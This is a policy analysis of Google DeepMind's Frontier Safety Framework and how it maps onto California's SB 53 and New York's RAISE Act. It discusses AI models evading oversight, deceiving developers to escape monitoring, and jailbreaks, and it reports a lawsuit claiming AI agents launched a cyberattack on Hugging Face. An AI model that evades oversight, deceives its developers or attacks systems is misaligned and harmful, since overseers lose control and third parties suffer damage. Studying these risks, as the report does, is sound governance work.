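# Google's Frontier Safety Framework under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

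## The Framework and the two state laws

Google's Frontier Safety Framework sets out how the company tests its most capable AI models for the ability to cause severe harm, and how it decides whether a model with such an ability can be deployed. It covers help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation of people, and AI systems that speed up AI research or escape human control. Google handles other problems with its models under separate policies. The company published the first version voluntarily in May 2024. California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish and follow such a framework since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will impose a similar duty from 1 January 2027.

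### Four versions

Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, is now on version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Version 1.0, of 17 May 2024, introduced the system of capability thresholds on which all later versions are based. SB 53 came sixteen months after version 1.0 and was the first frontier AI safety law in the United States, according to *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin.

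Version 2.0 followed on 4 February 2025. It contained an exploratory approach to deception by the model itself, with warning levels for when a model "starts to think deceptively". The quoted phrase comes from *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), Google's announcement of the next version.

The next version, 3.0, came out on 22 September 2025. Google added harmful manipulation to the list of dangers and narrowed its definitions of the critical thresholds. It also extended its safety reviews, previously triggered only by outside releases, to large-scale use of some models inside the company. Misalignment, the risk that a model acts on aims its makers did not intend, remained a minor part of the framework. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the text of version 3.0, describes its misalignment thresholds as "exploratory and intended for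 illustration only" and gives no rule for accepting or refusing the risk.

With version 3.1, on 17 April 2026, Google created a lower tier of thresholds, merged misalignment into the domain of AI research risks, and added a rule for accepting that risk. It also raised the security it recommends against insiders and non-state attackers, and added a glossary and a short description of internal governance. A small but important edit changed how the Framework introduces its conditions for accepting a dangerous model. Version 3.0 used "if, for example" and version 3.1 uses only "if", so the conditions now read as the test itself rather than as examples.

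### Capability levels

The main threshold is the Critical Capability Level (CCL), which Google DeepMind defines as a level of capability at which a model, without safeguards, may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To set a CCL, Google identifies the foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then determines the minimum capabilities a model would need to help someone cause harm in those ways.

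Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats give the clearest example. A model reaches the CBRN CCL when it gives people with low to medium resources enough "uplift" to add expected harm on a severe scale. Uplift means help beyond what those people could get without generative AI, so a model that can provide dangerous facts does not reach the CCL if they could get just as far without it.

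Version 3.1 adds a tier below the CCL, called the Tracked Capability Level (TCL). A model reaches the CBRN TCL when it gives the same kind of people uplift that creates a material risk of attacks causing "significant but not severe harm". Google does not define "significant" or "severe" by a number of deaths or a sum of money. It uses its own judgement to decide where one ends and the other begins, and an outsider with only the published text could not tell on which side of that line a given model falls.

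Google sets an alert threshold slightly below a CCL because it tests its models at intervals, and a model might cross the CCL between tests. A result above the threshold means that this could happen before the next full assessment. Google then examines how close the model is to the CCL and draws up a response plan, which will usually mean applying safeguards. If Google finds the risk acceptable and the CCL still distant, however, the plan may be to move the alert threshold. This is sensible when a test has turned out too easy, but it also means that crossing the threshold does not commit Google to any particular safeguard.

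Besides the CBRN pair, version 3.1 has five levels:

| Domain | Level | What the model can do | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CCL | Help with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation | CCL (exploratory) | Systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as a reasonable result | 2+ |
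| AI research and misalignment | TCL | Understand its own situation and evade basic oversight so well that Google cannot rule out its undermining human control | No fixed level |
| AI research and misalignment | CCL (acceleration) | Has already sped up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates | 3 |
| AI research and misalignment | CCL (automation) | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | 4 |

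The security levels follow a scale from RAND, an American research organisation, for protecting a model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. A thief who has the weights can strip out the model's safeguards. The CBRN CCL is also assigned level 2+, RAND's second level with extra defences against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Google stops there because it reasons that the people who would gain most from CBRN help are unlikely to be capable of a sophisticated theft.

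### The five steps of version 3.1

In the first step, risk identification, Google surveys the harms its models could cause, picks out those that could be significant or severe, and writes specific scenarios for them. This step produced the four domains, and Google can add others.

The next step is to assess inherent risk, which is the risk a model would pose with no safeguards. Before the first external release of a new frontier model, Google conducts a "critical capability assessment". This relies mainly on "early warning evaluations", which are tests of dangerous abilities built around the scenarios. The testers try to give the model the software tools and computing time that outside users would give it, because a model tested without them can look weaker than the products people build on it. For the AI research levels, Google may also look at how much its models are speeding up its own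 work, because it argues that outsiders are unlikely to try much harder than Google does to speed up AI research this way.

The rule for reassessing later versions of a model has loosened. Under version 3.0 of the framework, Google DeepMind was to reassess a model whenever a new version had meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. Under version 3.1, Google must reassess only if it also believes that the change could materially undermine its reasons for considering the model's risk acceptable. Google may also skip the assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, if the "appropriate governance function", an unnamed internal body, finds the remaining risk acceptable.

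Mitigation is the third step. Security mitigations protect the weights from theft and tampering. Deployment mitigations make a model in use harder to abuse, or restrain a misaligned one. Google may train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor what it does, verify users, suspend accounts and patch "jailbreaks", which are tricks for getting around a model's refusals. Google leaves the list open and may wait until a model reaches a capability level to choose the measures.

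In the fourth step, residual risk assessment, Google estimates the risk that remains with safeguards in place. Staff attack the safeguards to test whether they work. They can also consider how widely the model will be released and how often people have attempted this kind of misuse. If the model has reached a CCL, they must also write a safety case, which is an assessable argument that the severe risks have fallen to an acceptable level.

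For misuse risks, Google may also consider what other companies' models already offer. If a rival's public model has the same dangerous ability and weaker safeguards, Google can treat its own release as adding little risk. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every developer applied it, the least careful one would set the standard for all. Google DeepMind concedes that some of its safeguards will protect society only if other developers match them.

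The last step is risk acceptance. A model below every TCL and CCL passes without further argument. If a model has reached a misuse level, it passes on two conditions:

- Google judges that the deployment mitigations have brought the remaining risk down to an acceptable level. This applies only to external release.
- The weights have the recommended security, or Google finds the existing security adequate on other grounds, such as parity with what protects similar models. Google may also decide that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

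The conditions for AI research and misalignment are similar, but the first also covers "high-risk internal deployment", such as using a model to build Google's own security infrastructure or to automate AI research. None of the five steps sets a numerical limit on risk. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis", and says the aim is to balance safety with innovation.

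### California's SB 53

SB 53 grew out of Governor Gavin Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047, a stricter bill. After the veto, Newsom convened a working group to design a policy for frontier models, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recounts in its analysis *SB 53* (2025). He signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

California's *SB 53* (2025), formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to "frontier developers", defined as those who have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. This total includes later fine-tuning as well as the training run. Its heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Google's revenue is hundreds of billions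 of dollars, so in practice only the computing threshold matters in its case, because it determines which models the law covers.

Most of the duties turn on the term "catastrophic risk". It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also be doing one of the following:

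- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or that would, in a human, be murder, assault, extortion or theft;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

On this wording, a cyberattack seems to fall outside the definition if a criminal steers the model through every stage, however large the damage. Google's cyber CCL, by contrast, is about models helping people carry out such attacks. The statute also excludes falls in share prices, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from information that is publicly available elsewhere in similar form.

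A large frontier developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that describes how the developer approaches ten listed topics. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish the new text, with a justification, within 30 days of making a material change.

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and state how much outside evaluators were involved. A model card or system card, the technical profile that companies usually issue with a model, can serve as the report. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, but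 they must explain the redactions and keep the unredacted text for five years.

Developers also give the state information that is not made public. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they specify. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and death or injury from stolen weights or from loss of control of a model. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must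 tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The first official summary of incidents, with the companies' names removed, is due from 1 January 2027.

SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about how they are following their own framework. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. A separate chapter protects employees who work on these risks and report dangers or violations.

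A large developer that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state Attorney General can sue for it. That is a small sum for Google. But a developer now violates the law if it fails to follow its own framework, so the Attorney General can sue Google for breaking a commitment it once made voluntarily, if the commitment is still in the current text.

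The Attorney General can also enforce other laws, because the duties in SB 53 add to existing law. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over a cyberattack that the company's AI agents launched on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance statutes, not SB 53.

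### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, according to the law firm briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Hochul objected at the time that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and had already agreed changes with the legislature. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, bringing the act largely into line with California's SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

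The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeals and replaces the December text. Its definition of catastrophic risk and its thresholds for computing power and revenue match California's. The duties to publish a framework and transparency reports are nearly identical, though New York requires a framework to describe the developer's practices "in detail", words that SB 53 lacks. *S. 8828* has no counterpart to California's whistleblower chapter.

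The RAISE Act requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, while SB 53 allows 15 days. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a company cannot gain time by delaying its own conclusion.

New York also requires large frontier developers to register. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file with a new office inside the Department of Financial Services. The statement lists the company's identity, addresses, major owners and three contacts, and the company must renew it at least every two years. Registered developers share the cost of running the scheme. The office can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file or leaves false information uncorrected.

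The same office can write rules to implement the act and may consider further reporting duties, such as requiring developers to send it their frameworks. SB 53 gives no state agency comparable power. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate federal incident-reporting standards as a substitute for the state's, and another department recommends updates to the definitions each year, but new duties would require new legislation. New York's requirements could therefore expand without new legislation, and a framework that satisfies both laws in January 2027 may not satisfy New York's for long.

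The RAISE Act's penalties for breaching its main duties are up to $1 million for a first violation, the same maximum as SB 53, and up to $3 million for each later one. As in California, the Attorney General brings the case, and private parties cannot sue under the act.

As of December 2026, the RAISE Act is not yet in force. The new office made its first full-time hire in September, as Spangler reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). By mid-November it had opened registration, and Attorney General Letitia James had announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Large developers have until 1 January 2027 to register. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares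 with California's and New York's.

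## How the Framework's text answers the legal duties

### How Google presents the document

Google names neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act in the body of version 3.1. The only trace of either is a link in a footnote that lists outside work that informed the Framework. The link leads to the page where the AI developer Anthropic introduced a compliance document for SB 53. On its web page about the Framework, Google DeepMind describes it as part of the company's approach to safety and mentions no legal duty. Google appears not to have said publicly that the Framework is its "frontier AI framework" under either law, although it may have told a regulator so.

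Other companies have been explicit. Before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic announced that a new Frontier Compliance Framework would serve as its framework under the law and that its older Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. OpenAI has also published a separate compliance document, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI. The reviewer considers separate documents unnecessary and tentatively welcomes Google's decision to keep one.

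SB 53 requires large developers to publish their framework "clearly and conspicuously", and Google's Framework is the obvious candidate to meet that requirement. Its wording also suggests that Google wrote version 3.1 with regulation in mind. For example, it now has a test for when a new version of a model counts as a "substantial modification", a phrase close to the statute's. If Google uses the Framework to comply with the law, every commitment in it is potentially enforceable, so Google has a reason to word its commitments cautiously. Anthropic can promise more in its voluntary policy with less legal risk.

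SB 53 also requires a justification for material changes. Google issued press releases for earlier versions of the Framework but not for version 3.1, though it marked its September 2025 announcement as updated on the day version 3.1 was released. The Framework ends with a list of six changes, mostly without reasons for them.

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared versions 3.0 and 3.1 commitment by commitment and found 27 material changes. Google's account of the revision clearly identified 14 of them, pointed loosely to 10, and omitted 3, the best result among the eight revisions Zhu scored this way. It clearly identified eight of the ten changes that strengthened a commitment but none of the six that weakened one. These numbers are small, and language models did much of the coding, with most disagreement over what counts as clear. Zhu argues that a general explanation satisfies SB 53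 because the law requires a justification, not a list of changes.

### The ten required contents

The framework duty in California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to describe how it "approaches" ten matters. This is a modest demand. In Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025), an analyst at Georgetown University said that complying with SB 53 would be easier than complying with the bill that preceded it, because the companies covered were "basically already doing these things". The law does not prescribe particular tests, so even a vague passage can count as a description of an approach. The last column below therefore rates how much an outsider could hold Google to, not whether Google complies.

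| Required content | Answer in version 3.1 | How specific |
|---|---|---|
| Standards and best practices | Links to a UK government paper, industry publications and rivals' frameworks; use of RAND's security levels | Low: no formal national or international standard |
| Capability thresholds | Five CCLs, two TCLs, and alert thresholds below the CCLs | Medium: definitions in words, without figures |
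| Mitigations | A process for building and testing safeguards, with examples | Medium: clear steps, but a free choice of measures |
| Review before deployment or extensive internal use | An internal body must accept the remaining risk before external release and some high-risk internal use | Medium: narrower than the law on internal use |
| Third-party assessment | External experts "as needed" | Low: no fixed role or occasion |
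| Updates and substantial modifications | A yearly review, or an earlier one on stated grounds; a two-part test for new model versions | High |
| Security of unreleased weights | A recommended security level for each CCL | High on goals, lower on measures |
| Critical safety incidents | Monitoring after release, with a mention of response and reporting | Low: no procedure |
| Internal governance | One paragraph | Low: no named roles |
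| Risks from internal use | Periodic assessments once a model reaches the misalignment TCL | Medium |

New York's list is nearly the same, but it sets a higher bar by requiring a description "in detail". *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, Gluck's analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum, which predates the March amendments, notes that New York also asked how a developer "handles" each matter. That wording might signal a greater expectation of working procedures, though Gluck thought the distinction might have no practical effect. The "in detail" requirement is harder to dismiss, because a statement that experts take part "as needed" describes an approach, but hardly in detail. By January 2027, Google may therefore have to expand the entries rated low.

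### Security and internal use

Google is most concrete about protecting model weights. Earlier versions of the Framework recommended RAND's level 2 for dangerous misuse capabilities. Google's examples of the extra defences in Security Level 2+ include:

- dedicated insider risk teams, and background checks for staff with sensitive access;
- reviews of training data for signs of tampering;
- isolated environments for processing untrusted inputs;
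- simulated attacks by well-resourced adversaries;
- active searches for intruders, with incident response around the clock.

This fits the statute well, since SB 53 requires a developer to explain how it protects weights from "internal or external parties". But Google writes only that the measures "may include" these examples. It also adopts RAND's security goals without the benchmarks RAND published with them. That choice is defensible because RAND describes the benchmarks as informational and not as a compliance regime, but it leaves an auditor without a checklist. Google added Level 2+ to the scale, and an outsider could not tell which missing measure would put Google below it.

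Google sets its security levels by weighing protection against the burden on innovation. It accepts that state-backed attackers might want a model that greatly assists cyberattacks, but it expects automated defences and social adaptation to limit the damage from a theft, and concludes that more than level 2+ is probably not warranted. It reasons similarly about manipulation, where it expects harm to develop more slowly. For models that accelerate AI research, it recommends level 3 and no higher, because it expects the acceleration to come from whole systems and workflows rather than from the weights alone. For models that can automate the research, it recommends level 4 despite the burden on innovation, because a thief with enough computing power could quickly build something much more dangerous.

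On internal use, version 3.1 clearly improves on version 3.0, which had only illustrative misalignment levels. SB 53 addresses models "circumventing oversight mechanisms", and Google's new misalignment TCL covers the ability to "circumvent basic oversight mechanisms". When a model reaches that level, Google will periodically assess the risk of misalignment, including from high-risk internal deployments. If the risk is unacceptable, Google will add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

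The law's "extensively" and Google's "high-risk" still cover different internal uses. Thousands of Google employees could use a model at the CBRN CCL every day without the review that an external release requires. Google explains this by saying that background checks and access restrictions already deal with misuse by insiders.

### Where the match is weak

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk with numerical thresholds, whereas Google leaves "severe" harm undefined. Suppose a model could give a small group expert-level help in releasing a toxic chemical, and the attack would seriously injure 60 people, which is above the law's threshold of 50. Google could still class the harm as "significant but not severe", in which case the model would reach the CBRN TCL but not the CCL. Google would then have to assess the remaining risk, but it would not need a safety case, and the Framework recommends no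 security level for that TCL.

Other developers have published figures for severity. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) quotes OpenAI's definition of severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also quotes an xAI threshold for misuse, which was more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. If Google's unstated idea of severity is close to OpenAI's, a wide range of harms would be catastrophic under the law but not severe under the Framework.

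Version 2.0 of the Framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of substantial acceleration in AI progress. Version 3.0 replaced this figure with acceleration from "historical rates", and version 3.1 keeps that wording. Zhu points out that Google had announced that the definitions in version 3.0 were "sharpened".

The Framework gives few details about Google's use of outside experts. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess both catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of mitigations. Google says it may involve external experts when a model nears a capability level, but it does not specify who they are, what they can see or whether their findings affect its decisions. The closest the Framework comes to giving outsiders a role in assessing safeguards is a mention of bug bounties, which are rewards for finding flaws. SB 53 partly makes up for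 this by requiring Google to state in its transparency report how much third-party evaluators were involved. The public can therefore learn what happened with a particular model, but the Framework makes no commitment about outside evaluation of future models.

Google can also count other companies' weaker safeguards in favour of releasing a model. This provision first appeared in version 3.0, and OpenAI and Anthropic had comparable clauses in the frameworks Stelling and colleagues examined. SB 53 contains no such allowance. Its nearest exclusion covers information publicly available elsewhere in similar form, not capabilities a rival's model already offers. Google could argue that a release that adds little to the existing danger does not "materially contribute" to a catastrophe, as the definition requires. The statute does not settle whether that argument would succeed, and a court might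 disagree with it if Google's model were the one used in an attack.

The Framework has no separate section on incident response. Google mentions "detection, mitigation, response and/or reporting of incidents" as part of its monitoring after release, and says that incidents may lead it to update its risk assessments and safety cases. It does not specify who must act, how quickly, or when to restrict or withdraw a model. Elsewhere, Google says it "aims" to inform government authorities if a model at a CCL poses an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require reports of critical safety incidents whatever a developer's framework says, so this weaker wording does not reduce Google's legal duties, but the Framework gives outsiders little idea of how Google would carry them out.

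Google defends much of this flexibility on the grounds that the science of AI risk assessment is still developing and that it cannot always anticipate which mitigations will suit models beyond the current frontier. It also wants mitigations to be proportionate to the risk, and argues that its security recommendations will have limited benefit to society unless the whole field adopts them. These reasons are persuasive for the open list of safeguards and the absence of probability estimates. They do not explain why Google cannot define "severe" or say when it will bring in outside experts, since neither depends on further scientific progress.

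### When a released model is retrained

The rules for new versions of a model are more precise, and here the Framework and the law can diverge. Suppose Google releases a model after a full critical capability assessment, then trains it further to improve its programming and enable it to produce video.

When that training run ends, Google conducts a "material capability change assessment" on various checkpoints, which are saved versions of the model. Google compares the model's origin, size, the kinds of data it handles and its scores on general benchmarks with those of the last checkpoint that went through a full assessment. If Google finds no meaningful new capability and no material increase in performance, it does not need to repeat the full assessment.

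In this example the model has clearly improved, so Google must ask whether the improvement could materially undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. It may run a lighter set of dangerous-capability tests to confirm that the model is still below every TCL and CCL. If the model is still well below them, Google can release it without a new full assessment. If the model's better programming skills might have brought it to the cyber CCL, Google must do a full assessment.

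SB 53 requires a new transparency report when a developer deploys a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. The section containing this duty does not define the phrase, but developers must describe how they decide when it applies. Google appears to use the same two-part test that it uses to decide whether a model needs a new full assessment. If so, a version that adds video output but no relevant increase in danger would not count as substantially modified and would need no new report. Yet the report must list the kinds of output a model supports and its intended uses, both of which would have changed. A regulator could reasonably argue that such a version is substantially modified in the ordinary sense, and that the duty to describe a method does not allow developers to choose any method they like.

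Small releases raise a related problem, because Google may skip the full assessment if it considers them low-risk. According to Gluck's summary, the law's definition of deployment excludes access given for developing or evaluating the model. That exclusion would cover many trusted testers, but it does not seem to cover a few customers using a new model for their own work. For a release to those customers, Google would owe a transparency report, including a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, even though it might not have fully assessed the model.

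### Reviews of the text

The GovAI researcher judged version 3.1 "a meaningful improvement" overall. The researcher praised the TCLs because they trigger assessment and mitigation before a risk becomes severe, and recommended that other companies consider something similar. The researcher also welcomed Security Level 2+, especially the measures against insiders, and found the five-step process easier to follow than the earlier text.

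The researcher's criticisms largely concern the weak matches described above. The researcher wants firmer commitments on external review, noting that Anthropic has said it will seek such review of its risk reports under certain conditions. The researcher also asks Google to explain the difference between significant and severe CBRN harm, and finds the new governance section thin. A particular concern is the vague definition of the misalignment TCL, which the researcher calls arguably the most important TCL to get right. Google does not explain which tests would show that a model has reached this level.

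The most detailed scoring of the frameworks' texts predates version 3.1. Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0 to 100%, weighted the criteria by importance, and counted four areas of risk management equally. They assessed only what each framework commits its company to do, so firm promises scored higher than statements that a company "may" act, and good internal practice earned nothing unless the text mentioned it.

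Google scored 20%, slightly above the median of 18% and well below Anthropic's 34% and OpenAI's 33%. Its results by area were:

| Area | Google | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 22% | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 21% | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 27% | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 12% | 20% | 75% |

The last column shows what a company would score if, on each criterion, it adopted the strongest provision any of the twelve companies had published. Google did comparatively well on the range of risks it covers and on linking security levels to capabilities, but it scored only 10% for defining, even in words, how much risk it would tolerate.

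A framework can score low and still comply with the law, because the researchers deliberately used an aspirational standard and SB 53 requires much less. They also gave points for having a commitment, regardless of its quality, so a company could score well with a badly chosen threshold. Version 3.1 would probably gain some points for its extra tier of thresholds and its rule on misalignment risk, but its short governance paragraph contains few of the roles and checks the researchers looked for.

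The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Google DeepMind and four other developers published fuller frameworks as compliance deadlines approached, but finds that the frameworks have "weak teeth". According to the index, they sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to make decisions.

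## Who at Google is responsible

Under version 3.1 of the Framework, a model that has reached a capability level can go to outside users only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk. A governance function also reviews material updates to a safety case once the model is in use. Google does not define "governance function", even in the glossary it added to this version.

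In a three-sentence section on governance, Google DeepMind calls its governance structure "well-established and comprehensive" and says responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization". The structure includes legal, compliance and safety reviews, with procedures for escalation. Google does not name any person, team or council, or explain what happens when one review clears a model and another does not.

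### The councils in version 2.0

Google used to disclose more about who is responsible. Version 2.0 of the Framework gave three examples of bodies that would review and approve Google DeepMind's response plan when a model reached an alert threshold: the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.) The AGI Safety Council would also periodically review how Google was implementing the Framework.

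Version 2.0 introduced the councils with "such as" and joined them with "and/or", so Google could choose among them or use another body. Their stated task was to approve response plans. An unnamed "appropriate corporate governance body" would decide whether to release a model that had reached a CCL. That body may have been one of the three councils, but version 2.0 did not establish who could stop a release.

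Version 3.0 dropped the governance section, including the names of the councils. In the rule on releases, Google DeepMind also replaced "corporate governance body" with "governance function", a vaguer term that could mean a committee, a single executive or a procedure. Google no longer required anyone to approve a response plan. It also removed the statement that such a plan might put "deployment or further development on hold" until safeguards were adequate. Version 3.1 restored a governance heading but none of these details.

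Since version 3.0, Google has promised to assess its own adherence to the Framework at least once a year, and unnamed "corporate governance bodies" review the result. Version 2.0 required a release review only before general public release, but later versions also require one before other external releases and some internal uses. More decisions therefore need approval than in early 2025, though outsiders know less about who approves them.

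The effect is visible in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), a comparison of company frameworks. It lists version 3.0 as Google's current framework but relies on version 2.0 to describe who makes decisions at Google. The table below compares its findings on Anthropic and OpenAI with both versions of Google's framework.

| Framework | Who decides | Who advises or monitors | Who oversees |
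|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Company leadership | The Safety Advisory Group | The board's Safety and Security Committee |
| Google, version 2.0 | Councils for response plans; an unnamed body for releases | The AGI Safety Council | The councils; no role for the board |
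| Google, version 3.1 | An unnamed governance function | Nobody named | Unnamed governance bodies |

When a company names the roles that approve a model, an outsider can ask the people in those roles why they approved it. Naming the roles does not make the company cautious. OpenAI's leaders can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, and Anthropic's chief executive is one of the two people who decide. However, OpenAI's board committee can reverse a decision, a power that Google's Framework does not give to anyone identifiable.

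### What the laws ask for

SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe its approach to internal governance, but not to name a responsible officer. Google's three sentences loosely qualify as such a description, but they are unlikely to meet New York's requirement for detail.

New York requires developers to name some people, including three contacts in their registration with the state. But these contacts don't need to have any power over releases, and the registration is separate from the published framework.

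European rules may explain the wording of Google's section better than either state law. Google has signed the European Union's voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, signatories define responsibilities for the gravest risks "across all organizational levels", which is very close to Google's phrase. But the code goes much further and calls for a member of the management body to support and monitor risk management, a senior auditor to check the process, and a committee or independent body to oversee it. Signatories report to the EU's AI Office, so Google may have given European officials names that it has not published.

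### The Launch Review forum and the AGI Futures Council

Google comes closest to identifying the decision-maker in a document separate from the Framework, its February account of its work on responsible AI. That account, the *Progress Report* (2026), says that new models go to Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum, "which approves model releases". Applications built on the models go through separate reviews, so a browser agent that uses an approved model still needs its own clearance.

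The forum is probably the "governance function" for the public release of a new model, but Google has not said that the two are the same, and it published its description of the forum two months before version 3.1. The description does not say who sits on the forum, who chairs it, or whether a single member can hold up a release. Under version 3.1, a team that wants to use an unreleased model internally to automate AI research may also need a governance function to accept the risk first, even though the team is not asking for a release. Google does not say whether that request would go to the same forum.

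The AGI Futures Council is more senior but appears to have less direct power. Its members come from Google's senior management and the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. It offers them "perspectives and recommendations" on the long-term opportunities and risks of AGI, including technical safety, security, scientific projects and international standards. The council gives some directors a regular occasion to discuss severe risks, but Google does not mention it having a vote on particular models.

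Google mentions none of the three councils from version 2.0 in its passage on governance forums. They may still exist under the same names, or the Launch Review forum may have taken over their work.

### The people behind the Framework

The acknowledgements at the end of Version 2.0 are the fullest public list of the people involved. Google DeepMind credited five staff with developing the text under the leadership of nine others, including Four Flynn, Helen King, Anca Dragan and Demis Hassabis, who then ran the laboratory. Kent Walker, then Google's president of global affairs, was among the many other contributors. The part of Google that deals with governments therefore contributed to the Framework well before the 2026 reorganisation.

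Flynn, King and Dragan also signed the announcement of version 3.0 in September 2025. Flynn headed security and privacy at Google DeepMind, King led its responsibility work, and Dragan led its research on AI safety and alignment. Much of the Framework falls within their fields: protecting the weights, testing for misuse, and keeping models under human control. Dragan and the computer security specialist Raluca Ada Popa signed the account of the safety of Gemini 4 Argon, a Google model, that Google published in October 2026.

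These signatures show who speaks for the work in public, but not who can refuse a release. An executive can write the rules and present the results without having that power, and neither the acknowledgements nor the announcement assigns it to anyone.

### A new head for Google DeepMind

Sundar Pichai is chief executive of both Google and Alphabet. On 5 August 2026, Koray Kavukcuoglu took over Google DeepMind from Demis Hassabis, who moved to a chairman's role. *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) contains their messages to staff about the change. Kavukcuoglu had been the laboratory's chief technology officer and chief AI architect, and became its senior vice president, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Google Shakes up AI Division as DeepMind Chief Shifts Role* (2026).

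Hassabis wrote that he was handing over his "day-to-day operational responsibilities" to concentrate on "the big picture", because he felt that AGI was close. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that Pichai told staff Google had to "accelerate all this work". Decisions about particular models look like day-to-day operations, so Kavukcuoglu is now more likely than Hassabis to settle a dispute over a release, though this is an inference from their roles. Google has not published a rule giving either man the final decision under the Framework.

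### The AI Responsibility team

The second change was more contentious. In late August, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Google would move its AI Responsibility team, about 90 people led by King, from Google DeepMind to Global Affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy. The reporter, Erin Woo, had reviewed the internal email announcing the move, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). The team tests Google's models for CBRN risks and studies the psychological effects of chatbots on users. It therefore does at least part of the testing that the Framework depends on.

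Google planned the transfer for early September as part of a wider reorganisation, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). The press accounts were published before then, so they establish only that the transfer was planned. King's name is missing from the October account of Gemini 4 Argon. That would fit with her team having left the laboratory, but a change of signatories is weak evidence.

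Shopifreaks reported that staff told managers the move would weaken their independence and narrow their view of what the Gemini teams were building, and that some asked to join research groups instead. DIGITIMES described a related worry that the team would become less able to identify risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, from the whistleblower-support organisation Blueprint for Free Speech, also reported the concerns about access and independence.

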